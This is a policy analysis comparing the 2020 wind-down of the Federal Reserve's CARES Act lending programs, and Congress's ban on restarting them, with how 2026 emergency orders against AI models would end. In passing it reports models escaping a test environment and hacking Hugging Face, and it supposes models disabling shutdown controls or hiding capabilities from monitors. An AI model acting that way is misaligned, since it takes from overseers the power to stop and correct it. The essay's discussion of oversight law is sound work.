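These numbers are invented, but the result is within the range that Boyarchenko and colleagues found. Closing a program that would make little difference even in a panic could produce the same reaction, so we cannot infer from the size of the reaction how bad a panic without the programs would have been. The reaction does suggest that investors thought a panic fairly unlikely, or that they expected help if one came.

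Investors had good reasons to think a panic unlikely. Pfizer and Moderna had announced successful vaccine trials on 9 and 16 November, shortly before the letter. The same letter might have caused more alarm in September, when nobody knew whether the vaccines would work. But bond investors had little reason to consider the harm a panic would do to others, such as workers who would lose their jobs if their employers could not borrow. So even if investors were right about their own losses, the total damage could have been larger than spreads implied.

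The Fed was also still supporting markets by keeping its main interest rate near zero and running four emergency programs that Mnuchin had agreed to extend. One of these, the Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility, accepted some municipal debt as security, and market participants told Haughwout and colleagues that it had contributed significantly to the municipal market's recovery. Because markets in early 2021 had lost five programs but kept this other support, their calm is a poor guide to what happens when a government ends all its emergency support at once.

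Some investors had probably expected the programs to lapse on their published end date, so the letter would have only partly surprised them. Others could hope that Yellen would reverse the decision. Congress removed most of that hope in the days around 20 December, when its leaders agreed on the terms of the relief package. Those days would have been a better test of the closure's effect than the end of the year, when everybody already knew that the programs were closing, but Boyarchenko and colleagues do not report a result for them.

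Finally, investors may have expected the Fed to find a way to step in again. Boyarchenko and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, since a government that has rescued a market once may well do so again. Haughwout and colleagues raise the same possibility for cities and states, which might take more risks if they expect another rescue. If this explains the calm, the closure achieved less than Toomey wanted, because borrowers and investors still believed the government would protect them. The calm would also have depended partly on the belief that someone could restart the programs, or create similar ones, quickly enough to matter.

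## What it takes to restart a program that has been ended

Mnuchin had let the CARES Act facilities lapse, and a lapsed program can come back if the officials who approved it agree again. The Fed and Yellen could probably have reopened the facilities on a smaller scale without asking anyone else. Toomey wanted to require Congress's consent for that.

In his speech of 20 December, Toomey said Republicans wanted to take back the unused money, end the programs, stop a new Secretary from reopening them, and prevent anyone from creating a "clone" under another name. By his account, Schumer fought hardest over the clones, and the Democrats kept sending back drafts that did not mention them.

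### What Congress passed

The provisions are in Title X of Division N of Public Law 116-260, the relief package that became law on 27 December 2020. In Section 1003, Congress rescinded the $429 billion, which limited how large the programs could become if someone revived them later. Scott and colleagues point out that the rescission was not necessary to stop Yellen from investing the money, because the Treasury's authority to make new investments was about to expire.

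Section 1005 contains three restrictions, which White & Case's *Unlucky*, a law firm's analysis of the changes, quotes at length:

- After 31 December 2020, the Fed may not lend or buy assets through any Section 13(3) program in which the Treasury invested CARES Act money, apart from the Main Street loans already in progress.
- The Fed may not change the terms of those programs or move their CARES Act money into a new one, with a few exceptions, such as changes that reduce taxpayers' losses from defaults.
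- The Treasury may not use the ESF to back a Section 13(3) program "that is the same as" one of the CARES Act facilities, except TALF.

Congress therefore closed the 2020 version of TALF along with the rest, but left the Fed and the Treasury free to open another. Akin Gump's Republican summary explains that the Fed had first created a TALF in 2008. A program's age is not a very good guide to whether it will be needed again, but the exception fits Toomey's view that the other four programs went beyond the Fed's normal emergency role. In a new crisis, five Fed governors and the Treasury Secretary could open a TALF with ESF money, but they would need an act of Congress to open another Municipal Liquidity Facility with the same backing.

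### "Similar", "identical" and "the same"

Toomey's original proposal would have required Congress to approve any program "similar" to the five facilities. By Friday 18 December, Democratic aides considered this requirement the biggest obstacle to the relief package, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Republicans Bind Virus Aid to Limit on Fed Lending, Risking Bill* (2020). Congress planned to attach the package to a government funding bill, and without new money the government would partly shut down that night.

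Jeremy Kress, a law professor and former Fed attorney, complained that the proposal did not make clear how different a future program would have to be. This could have caused problems in a panic, when the Fed's lawyers might have had only a few days to decide whether a new program was too similar to an old one. Stephen Stanley, chief economist at the securities firm Amherst Pierpont, thought involving Congress could make the Fed's response too slow. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, replied that the proposal would "force accountability and consensus rather than allow unilateral action". But emergency lending already required the Fed and the Treasury to agree, so neither could act unilaterally.

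The Fed's own position is harder to establish. Bond Case Briefs reported that Powell and his colleagues had made clear they opposed any limits on their emergency powers. Toomey told reporters he had consulted Powell while drafting and that Powell "did not object", according to Bloomberg's *Stimulus Compromise Doesn’t Resolve Fed Emergency Powers Debate*. Both accounts may be true if Powell disliked the idea but did not want to lobby senators about a particular clause. Ben Bernanke, who had led the Fed through the 2008 crisis, publicly urged Congress on 19 December to leave the Fed's ability to respond to future crises "fully intact".

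Late that night, Toomey and Schumer reached a deal that removed the word "similar". In The Hill's *Toomey praises end of Federal Reserve lending programs, will support relief deal*, Toomey conceded that the word was too broad and might have covered programs he had not meant to ban. The Commercial Paper Funding Facility is a plausible example, although he did not name it. It supported the market in short-term corporate debt, so someone could easily have called it similar to the Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility.

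During the talks, the Democrats proposed banning only programs "identical to" the CARES Act facilities. Toomey refused, and explained why in a statement in the Congressional Record for 21 December. The Municipal Liquidity Facility could buy debt lasting up to three years. A new program could have had the same borrowers, rates and application process but allowed debt lasting up to ten years. It would not have been identical, so the ban would not have applied, even though the Fed would again have been lending directly to states and cities. The Fed and the Treasury could have revived all four programs by changing a term or two in each and giving it a new name. The negotiators settled on the wording "the same as" instead.

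Toomey was right that a ban on identical programs would have prevented very little. But his example helps his case, because the ten-year program would be more generous than the original. The Fed could also make the terms stricter by buying only one-year debt, charging a higher rate and lending only while private markets were frozen. That program would avoid most of what Toomey disliked about the Heroes Act, but under his reading of "the same as", it would still need Congress's approval.

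### Toomey's test and the narrower readings

Toomey thought that a new program was "the same as" an old one if it had the same purpose, and that anyone could find that purpose in the old program's term sheet. For the Municipal Liquidity Facility, he said, the purpose was to lend directly to states and cities by buying their new bonds. The test is clear in his example, but in other cases the result depends on how one describes the purpose. He treated buying a company's new bonds and buying its existing bonds as different purposes, although both are meant to help companies borrow. So a program that bought existing municipal bonds from investors would not be the same as the Municipal Liquidity Facility, though it might calm the market almost as well. If the purpose is instead "helping states and cities to borrow", the ban covers both programs and is nearly as broad as it would have been with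 the word "similar", which Toomey had agreed to remove.

Others thought the ban was much narrower. A Democratic congressional aide told Bloomberg that the Fed could create new programs with small differences. American Banker's *Toomey’s compromise on Fed authority cleared way for stimulus deal* reported that the ban covered "identical" facilities. Toomey had refused that word, and he complained about "uninformed reporters" who read the ban that way. But the law firm White & Case also concluded that the ESF restriction appears to cover only programs that are "exactly the same", and that Title X as a whole puts little or no effective limit on what the Fed can do in future. Notes on the Crises' *What the Hell is Going on With Federal Reserve Crisis Facilities?*, a commentary that favoured more lending, noted that Congress had not defined "the same as" and that the phrase could have many meanings.

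The negotiators rejected both "similar" and "identical", so the most natural reading lies between them. The ten-year municipal program is probably banned, and a program that reaches different borrowers or works in a clearly different way probably is not. Toomey's explanation deserves some weight because he was the main drafter and gave it before the bill became law. But Democrats had agreed to the same words and described them quite differently, and Schumer claimed that Toomey had dropped his "dangerous language". As with Section 4029, one negotiator's account of what everyone meant is weaker evidence than the text.

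### Lending without the ESF

The text of Section 1005 does not prevent the Fed from creating any emergency program that is the same as one of the four, although Toomey said it does. The words "the same as" appear only in the restriction on how the Treasury can use its own fund, the ESF. Under Section 1006, only the other two restrictions, on lending through the old programs and changing their terms, limit the authority the Fed had under Section 13(3) before the CARES Act. Sullivan & Cromwell's *COVID-19 “Phase IV” Stimulus* (2021), another law firm's analysis, likewise says that this earlier authority "remains unchanged".

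Toomey answered that the earlier authority had never covered these programs. He told reporters that they were "complete departures" from normal emergency lending, and that only the CARES Act had made them possible. The dates weaken his argument, because the Fed announced both corporate bond programs on 23 March 2020, four days before the CARES Act became law, and said the same day that it planned a Main Street program. His argument is somewhat stronger for the Municipal Liquidity Facility, which the Fed announced on 9 April, after the act passed. Even so, although the act gave the Treasury money to invest, it gave the Fed no new power to lend.

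The table shows who would have to agree to each kind of restart.

| Proposed step | On the text of the law | On Toomey's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Resume lending through one of the five old facilities | Congress | Congress |
| Open a new TALF with ESF money | The Fed and the Treasury Secretary | The Fed and the Treasury Secretary |
| Open a program "the same as" one of the other four, with ESF money | Congress | Congress |
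| Open the same kind of program without ESF money | The Fed and the Treasury Secretary | Congress |

Without ESF money, the Fed would need another way to protect itself from losses. White & Case suggests three options, the first two based on rescues in 2008. When the Fed took on risky assets from the investment bank Bear Stearns, JPMorgan agreed to bear some of the first losses. When the Fed lent to the insurer AIG, the government received a claim on the company's shares, so it could profit if AIG recovered. The third option is to lend less than the collateral is worth. If the Fed lends an investor $80 against a bond worth $100, the bond can lose a fifth of its value and still cover the loan.

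These methods would work better for some borrowers than for others. An investor who buys corporate bonds can pledge them and absorb the first losses, but a city that has lost tax revenue and wants to borrow for three years may have nothing suitable to pledge. The Fed could instead buy the city's debt under Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act, but only if the debt matures within six months. For Main Street borrowers, White & Case suggest that the Fed could lend to their banks through the discount window, perhaps by committing in advance to a series of short loans. The banks would then bear the risk that a borrower failed, which many would be reluctant to do in a recession.

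The Treasury could also back a program with money from outside the ESF, as White & Case note. But it can spend only money that Congress has made available, so it would have to go back to Congress unless it already had a suitable source.

So Congress left the Fed considerable legal freedom but made it harder to lend to risky borrowers. The Bond Buyer's *Relief bill leaves Fed with authority to create muni programs* quotes Brian Egan of the National Association of State Treasurers, who called the final version "far less restrictive" than the first proposal and thought the Fed still had plenty of tools. That is true of its powers in general, but without Treasury equity, the Fed would find it hardest to lend safely to the low-rated cities and counties that gained most from the municipal program in 2020.

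### What happened to later programs

Yellen did not test the limits of the ban. At her confirmation hearing in January 2021, she said that "as mandated by Congress", the facilities funded by the CARES Act would not be available. Notes on the Crises noted that her statement did not rule out new programs, but took it as a sign that the new administration would rely on spending bills instead. The ban may therefore have discouraged lending that it did not legally prevent. Calm markets are at least as good an explanation for why Yellen did not test the ban, since they gave her little reason to accept the political risk of a new program.

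The four programs that Mnuchin had extended also closed in 2021. The Fed let the programs for commercial paper, primary dealers and money market funds expire at the first opportunity, on 31 March. It extended the Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility to 30 June, and then to 30 July to give lenders time to finish processing loans. Toomey had feared that officials who could renew emergency programs would keep doing so, but Powell and Yellen let all four end when they could have renewed them. This is only modest evidence against his fear, because there was less political pressure to turn these programs into cheap credit for states or favoured industries.

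Congress did not bar the Fed from reviving these four programs, and reusing an existing design can save time. The Fed had first used versions of the commercial paper, primary dealer and money market programs in the 2008 crisis. When markets froze in 2020, it announced new versions of all three on 17 and 18 March. The CARES Act facilities became fully operational only between 12 May and 4 September, a delay that Scott and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of building complex programs from scratch. But reviving an old program is not always faster. The Fed announced a revived TALF on 23 March but took no loan requests until 17 June, about five weeks after it began buying through the newly designed Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility.

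A better test of how quickly officials can act without Congress came in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. On Sunday the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which used Section 13(3) to offer banks loans of up to one year. Many banks held government bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. The Fed lent against the bonds' full face value, so a bank could raise cash without selling them at a loss. Yellen approved the program and made up to $25 billion of ESF money available to cover losses.

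The ESF restriction did not block the program, because it lent to banks against safe securities and resembled none of the four banned facilities. The program's creation therefore shows that the Fed and the Treasury could still set up an ESF-backed program over a weekend, but it does not show how they would interpret "the same as" if cities or companies needed help.

The program's pricing was also a problem. By late 2023, banks could borrow from it at a lower rate than the Fed paid them on their deposits, and some borrowed just to collect the difference. With a gap of half a percentage point, a bank that borrowed $1 billion would earn $5 million a year without lending to anyone. This supports Toomey's point that cheap emergency credit attracts borrowers who do not need it. But without any ban on bringing the program back, the Fed corrected the mistake by raising the program's rate in January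 2024 and stopped making new loans on 11 March, the date it had announced at the start.

Some critics of the Fed's role wanted larger changes than Toomey's. *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020* (Menand, 2021) argued for reforming the law and set out three possibilities: a National Investment Authority, a fiscal emergency fund, and bank regulation for "shadow banks", which do much of what banks do without being regulated as banks. These proposals address why the Fed ends up lending so widely in a crisis. If another public body had money ready for businesses and local governments, or if fewer firms were vulnerable to panics, the exact wording of a ban on emergency lending would matter less.

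### The cost of forbidding a return

Letting a program lapse and forbidding its return require different justifications. Officials who let a program lapse need to think it is no longer worth running under current conditions, and they can reopen it if they are wrong. Congress needs a reason to distrust the judgment of future officials, including in unforeseen emergencies, to justify a ban.

The extra cost of a ban comes mostly from delay. Suppose a frozen market does $2 billion of damage a day, the Fed and the Treasury need three days to agree on a new program, and Congress needs another fourteen to permit it. The delay costs $6 billion if the program has merely lapsed and $34 billion if it has been banned. If the chance of such a panic is 2% a year, the extra $28 billion amounts to an expected cost of $560 million a year. The ban could still be worthwhile if it prevented enough bad lending,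 and its cost would be lower if the Fed could calm the market another way while it waited.

Toomey accepted that the programs might be needed again, though he thought it unlikely. If officials made "the compelling case", he told American Banker, "then we should give it to them." But a future Congress would have to agree and act quickly. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the government's bank rescue bill, and stock prices plunged before it passed a revised version four days later.

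The ban was also most useful in its first year or two, because Toomey was worried about a particular Treasury Secretary reopening particular programs while Democrats were asking for easier terms. The harm from delay continues for as long as the ban does, and Congress set no end date for the ban, though Toomey had insisted on one for the lending. A ban that expired at the end of 2022 would have met most of his concern and left later crises to the officials then in office.

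## How emergency orders against AI systems would end under current proposals

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted access to two AI models developed by Anthropic. Like the ban on restarting the lending programs, his order had no end date. He withdrew it 18 days later, but no rule set a deadline for doing so.

The 2020 lending programs would end unless the Fed and the Treasury agreed to extend them. By contrast, most of the binding AI measures that governments had in law, used or proposed in 2026 continue until the official or agency that started them ends them, and the developer has to ask for relief. The main exception is a proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, under which an order would lapse unless the government went to court within three days.

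### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had developed Fable 5 to bring the capabilities of Mythos 5, its most powerful model for cybersecurity, to the public. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Amazon and other companies had warned the Commerce Department that people could get around the models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them, and use them to do harm.

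Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", and he threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice.

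The government restricted access for foreigners, and Anthropic extended the restriction to everyone. If Anthropic had found a reliable way to check its users' nationality, it could have restored service to Americans without asking permission. Only the Commerce Department could restore access for foreigners, by granting licences or withdrawing the letter.

Lutnick ended the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and about 100 organisations regained access. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

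His explanation was brief. He referred in the announcement to an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that he lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks". Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the company had added safeguards. These accounts do not specify what Anthropic had to show before the controls ended.

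Anthropic disputed the original danger, saying the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If so, Fable 5 was no more dangerous in this respect than models that stayed on sale, and the government could have lifted the controls as soon as it had checked the claim. If Anthropic was wrong, there was a specific problem that its later commitments needed to fix. The government has not published a finding that would settle the question.

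The same department imposed and ended the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Was the June order lawful?

Lutnick relied partly on a statute that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology, but his letter did not say when the controls would end. He also cited a regulation about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreign nationals from every country.

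Mayer Brown and *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, both question whether the law authorized the order. People who use Fable 5 over the internet receive its answers, but not its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power. As with S. 4775 in 2020, though, a pending bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means.

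The order was easier to challenge in court than Mnuchin's decision. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It had lost a service it was already using, whereas a county in 2020 could complain only that it might need a loan later. But Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the suit was filed, which probably left a judge with much less to decide. Courts sometimes continue with such a case if the government could easily repeat what it did, and that may apply here because the department could still send another letter.

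Congress had no formal role and could end the controls only by passing a law. Within a week of the order, members wrote to the department to ask about the order's implications for the wider AI industry (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) introduced a bill that would create a dedicated power to shut down AI systems. Lieu cited the White House's recent restrictions on new models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). He also cited an incident OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier, in which two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

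Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Homeland Security Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
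- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The order could range from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system, and the bill gives it no end date. A developer that objected would have to meet two deadlines:

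- Within 48 hours of the order, it could ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the silence would count as a refusal.
- Within 60 days of the order, it could ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

Even a developer that used the full 48 hours would have its refusal by the seventh day, leaving 53 days to go to court. That is probably long enough to argue that the Secretary was wrong to issue the order, but it may be too short to fix the underlying problem. A developer that needed ten weeks to find out why its model resisted a shutdown, retrain it and test the new version would miss both deadlines, and the bill gives it no later right to ask for the order to end. It could still write to the Secretary, and might be able to challenge a refusal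 under general administrative law, but the bill would not require the Secretary to review the order as conditions changed.

The developer's best argument from the text is that the action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A complete shutdown might be proportionate on the first day and excessive three months later. But the requirement concerns what the Secretary may order, so a court could reasonably judge the order by the facts on the day the Secretary issued it.

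The bill also requires the Secretary to report to Congress on the incident and the order, but it sets no deadline and does not require another report if the order continues. A developer that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers firms that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, and a firm at that minimum could owe that full amount after 25 days.

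The June order might not have qualified under this bill, because the government acted on a jailbreak that researchers had found, not on serious harm or a model that had escaped control. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach might not qualify either, since it began inside a test of an unreleased model and the bill excludes incidents in "structured testing". The bill would not change the Commerce Department's export powers, so officials could still use a licence letter, with its own legal risks, to stop a model if the incident fell outside the bill.

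On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which a member would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve in the next Congress, because Democrats will control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership.

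### ARI's 72-hour limit

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, released in August 2026, is a plan for legislation, not yet a bill. It covers developers that have spent at least $100 million training AI models in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a level only the largest training runs reach.

Under the plan, Congress would name the senior officials who could issue emergency orders. They could halt the development, internal use or release of a model, require specific safeguards, or recall a model already in use. An order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then remain in force during an expedited review, but it would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence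 of severe harm that was happening or imminent.

Under ARI's plan, the government could therefore act before an incident, which the Kill Switch Act does not allow, but it would soon have to justify its order to a judge. Suppose a model disables its own shutdown controls at noon on a Monday, and the government immediately orders the developer to take it offline. Under the Kill Switch Act, the developer has until noon on Wednesday to petition the Secretary. If the Secretary ignores the petition, it counts as refused by noon the following Monday, and the model stays offline. Under ARI's plan, the government has until noon on Thursday to go to court. If it misses that deadline, the developer can switch the model back on.

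ARI does not propose a length for the court's fixed period. A ten-day limit could allow a dangerous model to return because a judge was slow, while a six-month limit could let a weak order keep a safe model offline for that long without a ruling. The plan also does not specify how long an order would last after a court upheld it, and on this point it is no clearer than the Kill Switch Act. The developer could appeal, but an appeal normally tests whether the first court was right on the evidence it had, not whether the danger has since passed.

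The 72-hour limit might also apply to only a few stoppages. ARI expects officials to use the emergency power rarely, because every developer would have to publish a safety framework that includes conditions for stopping. If someone disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt until the dispute was resolved, and ARI sets no time limit on these halts. If the frameworks worked as ARI hopes, most stoppages would happen under them, and a long technical disagreement could keep a model offline without a judge's approval.

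The whole system would end after nine years, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review each part beforehand. Nine years is too long to help a developer under a particular order much, but Congress would have to vote again if it wanted officials to keep the power. A House discussion draft contained a shorter sunset clause for a different purpose. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years unless Congress renewed the provision, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

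ARI's sunset clause would raise a problem like the one Section 4029 raised. If a court upheld an order in the eighth year and Congress then let the law expire, it would be unclear whether the order ended too or stayed in force because the power was valid when it was used. Congress could avoid that dispute by saying which it intended.

### The EU's power to recall a model

European Union law already includes a comparable power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

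Article 93 contains no time limit or renewal procedure, so a restriction could continue until the Commission chose to lift it. Before any restriction begins, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers measures to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare the matter closed. Lutnick also seems to have ended the Fable 5 controls in return for commitments, but the EU procedure would record such commitments in a formal decision.

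### Requests to hold back a release

The US government also delayed model releases in 2026 without ordering developers to wait. In June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu 2026), the order forbids mandatory licensing, and the government has no legal means of enforcing the review. On paper, a developer can release a model even if the reviewers are not satisfied.

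In practice, developers had good reasons to cooperate. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in late June the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving access customer by customer. Mayer Brown quotes an unnamed developer, evidently OpenAI, calling its limited release a "short-term step" towards wider availability "in the coming weeks". OpenAI could legally have refused, but the request came two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, and the administration could have sent OpenAI a similar one.

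A request can be harder to end than an order. Legion LegalTech could at least challenge Lutnick's letter in court, and Lutnick could withdraw it. A developer that agrees to wait has no decision to appeal, and the government does not have to announce that it is satisfied. In September the White House also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep models from British testers, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reportedly wanted to ensure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. That condition for ending the delay is vague, since nobody can show that every important system is secure.

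The review criteria are not public either. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A developer might learn the criteria privately, but its customers and competitors cannot judge whether a delay has gone on too long.

Several proposals would replace this informal system. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require a review by the National Security Agency and penalize developers that did not comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). OpenAI's plan for federal legislation would make testing before release mandatory, but the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if they missed their deadline. An overworked agency would therefore delay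 nobody for long, but it might let a dangerous model through untested. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) concludes that the testing requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish on time. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse a release.

### Anthropic's own pauses

Developers can also stop without a government request. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several limits on the company's work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, postponed early training of its next model from November to January, and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones.

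These measures end in different ways. The training delay lasts six weeks, during which Anthropic is moving technical staff to safety and security work and setting up computers that better protect its model weights from theft. The 14-day wait applies to each new model and expires automatically. The release pause is supposed to let safety measures catch up with development. Scripps News gives no end date for it, and Anthropic will have to judge when the safety measures have caught up.

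Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Because Anthropic has no specific fault to fix, outsiders will find it harder to assess a decision to end the delay. The company also has a financial reason to resume training. It had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei described the delays as costly. Anthropic could restart early without a regulator's agreement, and doing so would probably break no law.

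A voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, may add some outside scrutiny. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could warn a board that a model was not ready, but neither milestone gives the auditor a vote on when a pause should end.

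### If nobody acts

The table sets out the main measures as they stood at the beginning of December 2026.

| Measure | Who starts it | How long it lasts | Who can extend or end it | If nobody acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary | No end date; 18 days in practice | Commerce Secretary | Controls continue | Withdrawn 30 June |
| Kill Switch Act order | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two officials | No end date | The Secretary, or a court if the developer petitions in time | Order continues | Bill in House committee |
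| ARI emergency order | Senior officials named in law | 72 hours, or longer if the government goes to court | A court | Order lapses | Proposal only |
| EU restriction or recall | European Commission | No end date | European Commission | Restriction continues | Power in law |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Developer, by submitting a model | Up to 30 days | Developer, in law | Release can go ahead | In use; criteria unpublished |
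| Staged release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the administration's request | No fixed date; OpenAI expected weeks | OpenAI in law, with government approval in practice | Limited release continues | Began in late June |
| Anthropic's release pause | Anthropic | No date reported | Anthropic | Pause continues | Announced 30 November |

Officials who could lift an order have the same reason to wait as officials who could close a lending program, because people are more likely to notice the mistake of ending either one too early than too late. An order without an end date makes this problem worse, because a cautious official can keep it in force by doing nothing.

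The Fable 5 case is some evidence that orders can end quickly anyway. But Anthropic was a large company whose product, by the company's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and its customers included organisations that defend critical infrastructure. A smaller developer with fewer important customers might have waited longer for the Commerce Department's attention.

None of the powers to issue binding orders has a clear rule on when officials can issue a new order after the first one ends. Lutnick could have sent Anthropic a new letter the day after he withdrew the first. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to determine that an incident "has occurred", but it does not require a new incident for a second order. ARI's plan does not address whether officials could issue another 72-hour order on the same evidence when the first one lapsed. If they could, ten orders in a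 row would keep a model offline for 30 days before any judge had to see the evidence.

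## Who should be able to extend or end an AI overseer's emergency measures

A law on emergency orders has to cover who may extend or repeat an order, as well as who may issue the first one, because repeated orders could keep a model offline indefinitely. In 2020, different people held the powers to start, extend, restart and fund the Fed's lending programs, and the less conspicuous powers decided the outcome. Mnuchin closed the programs by declining to extend them, and Congress kept most of them closed by changing the rule for restarting them.

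### Five powers over one measure

The table separates these powers and gives a rough equivalent for each when an AI overseer halts a model.

| Power | Lending programs in 2020 | Equivalent for an AI halt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Five Fed governors, with the Treasury Secretary's approval | Issuing the emergency order |
| Extending | The Fed and the Treasury Secretary, who both had to agree | Keeping the order in force past its end date |
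| Ending early | Probably the Fed alone | Withdrawing the order before that date |
| Restarting | The Fed and the Treasury Secretary, until Congress took over part of the power | Issuing a new order after the first one ends |
| Controlling money or access | The Treasury Secretary, then Congress | Paying the overseer's staff and making sure they can test the model |

The entry for ending early is an inference. The Fed ran the SPVs, and it cut its daily bond purchases by about 95% between June and November, so it could probably have stopped lending without Mnuchin's agreement.

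An AI halt needs much less money than a lending program, but it needs a steady supply of information. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) discusses plans for an AI version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices US brokerage firms and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that developers currently decide, one release at a time, whether to let outside evaluators see their models. They recommend that developers promise several years of funding and model access in the same agreement, so that developers cannot quietly withdraw either.

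This matters even more in an emergency. If a developer stops cooperating once its model is offline, the overseer's evidence will soon be a month old, and a halt that needs fresh evidence will lapse. Mnuchin's request for the Treasury equity would similarly have limited the programs even if someone had extended them.

Someone also has to decide what must stop on an end date. In 2020, Mnuchin made that decision in practice, and no court was likely to review it. Careful drafting can leave less to interpret. The National Emergencies Act, a 1976 law on the US president's emergency powers, provides that ending an emergency does not affect legal proceedings already under way, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. An AI law could likewise provide that ending an emergency does not affect existing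 orders, and name a court to settle any remaining dispute.

### Ending too soon and lasting too long

An overseer can err by lifting a halt while the model is still dangerous or by keeping it after the danger has passed. The overseer can use the same test as for extending a lending program, and continue the halt for another period if *p* × *D* is greater than *c*. Here *p* is the chance that the danger persists, *D* is the extra harm from ending the halt now instead of at the next review if the model is still dangerous, and *c* is the harm the halt itself causes over that period, including the developer's lost revenue and the work its customers cannot do.

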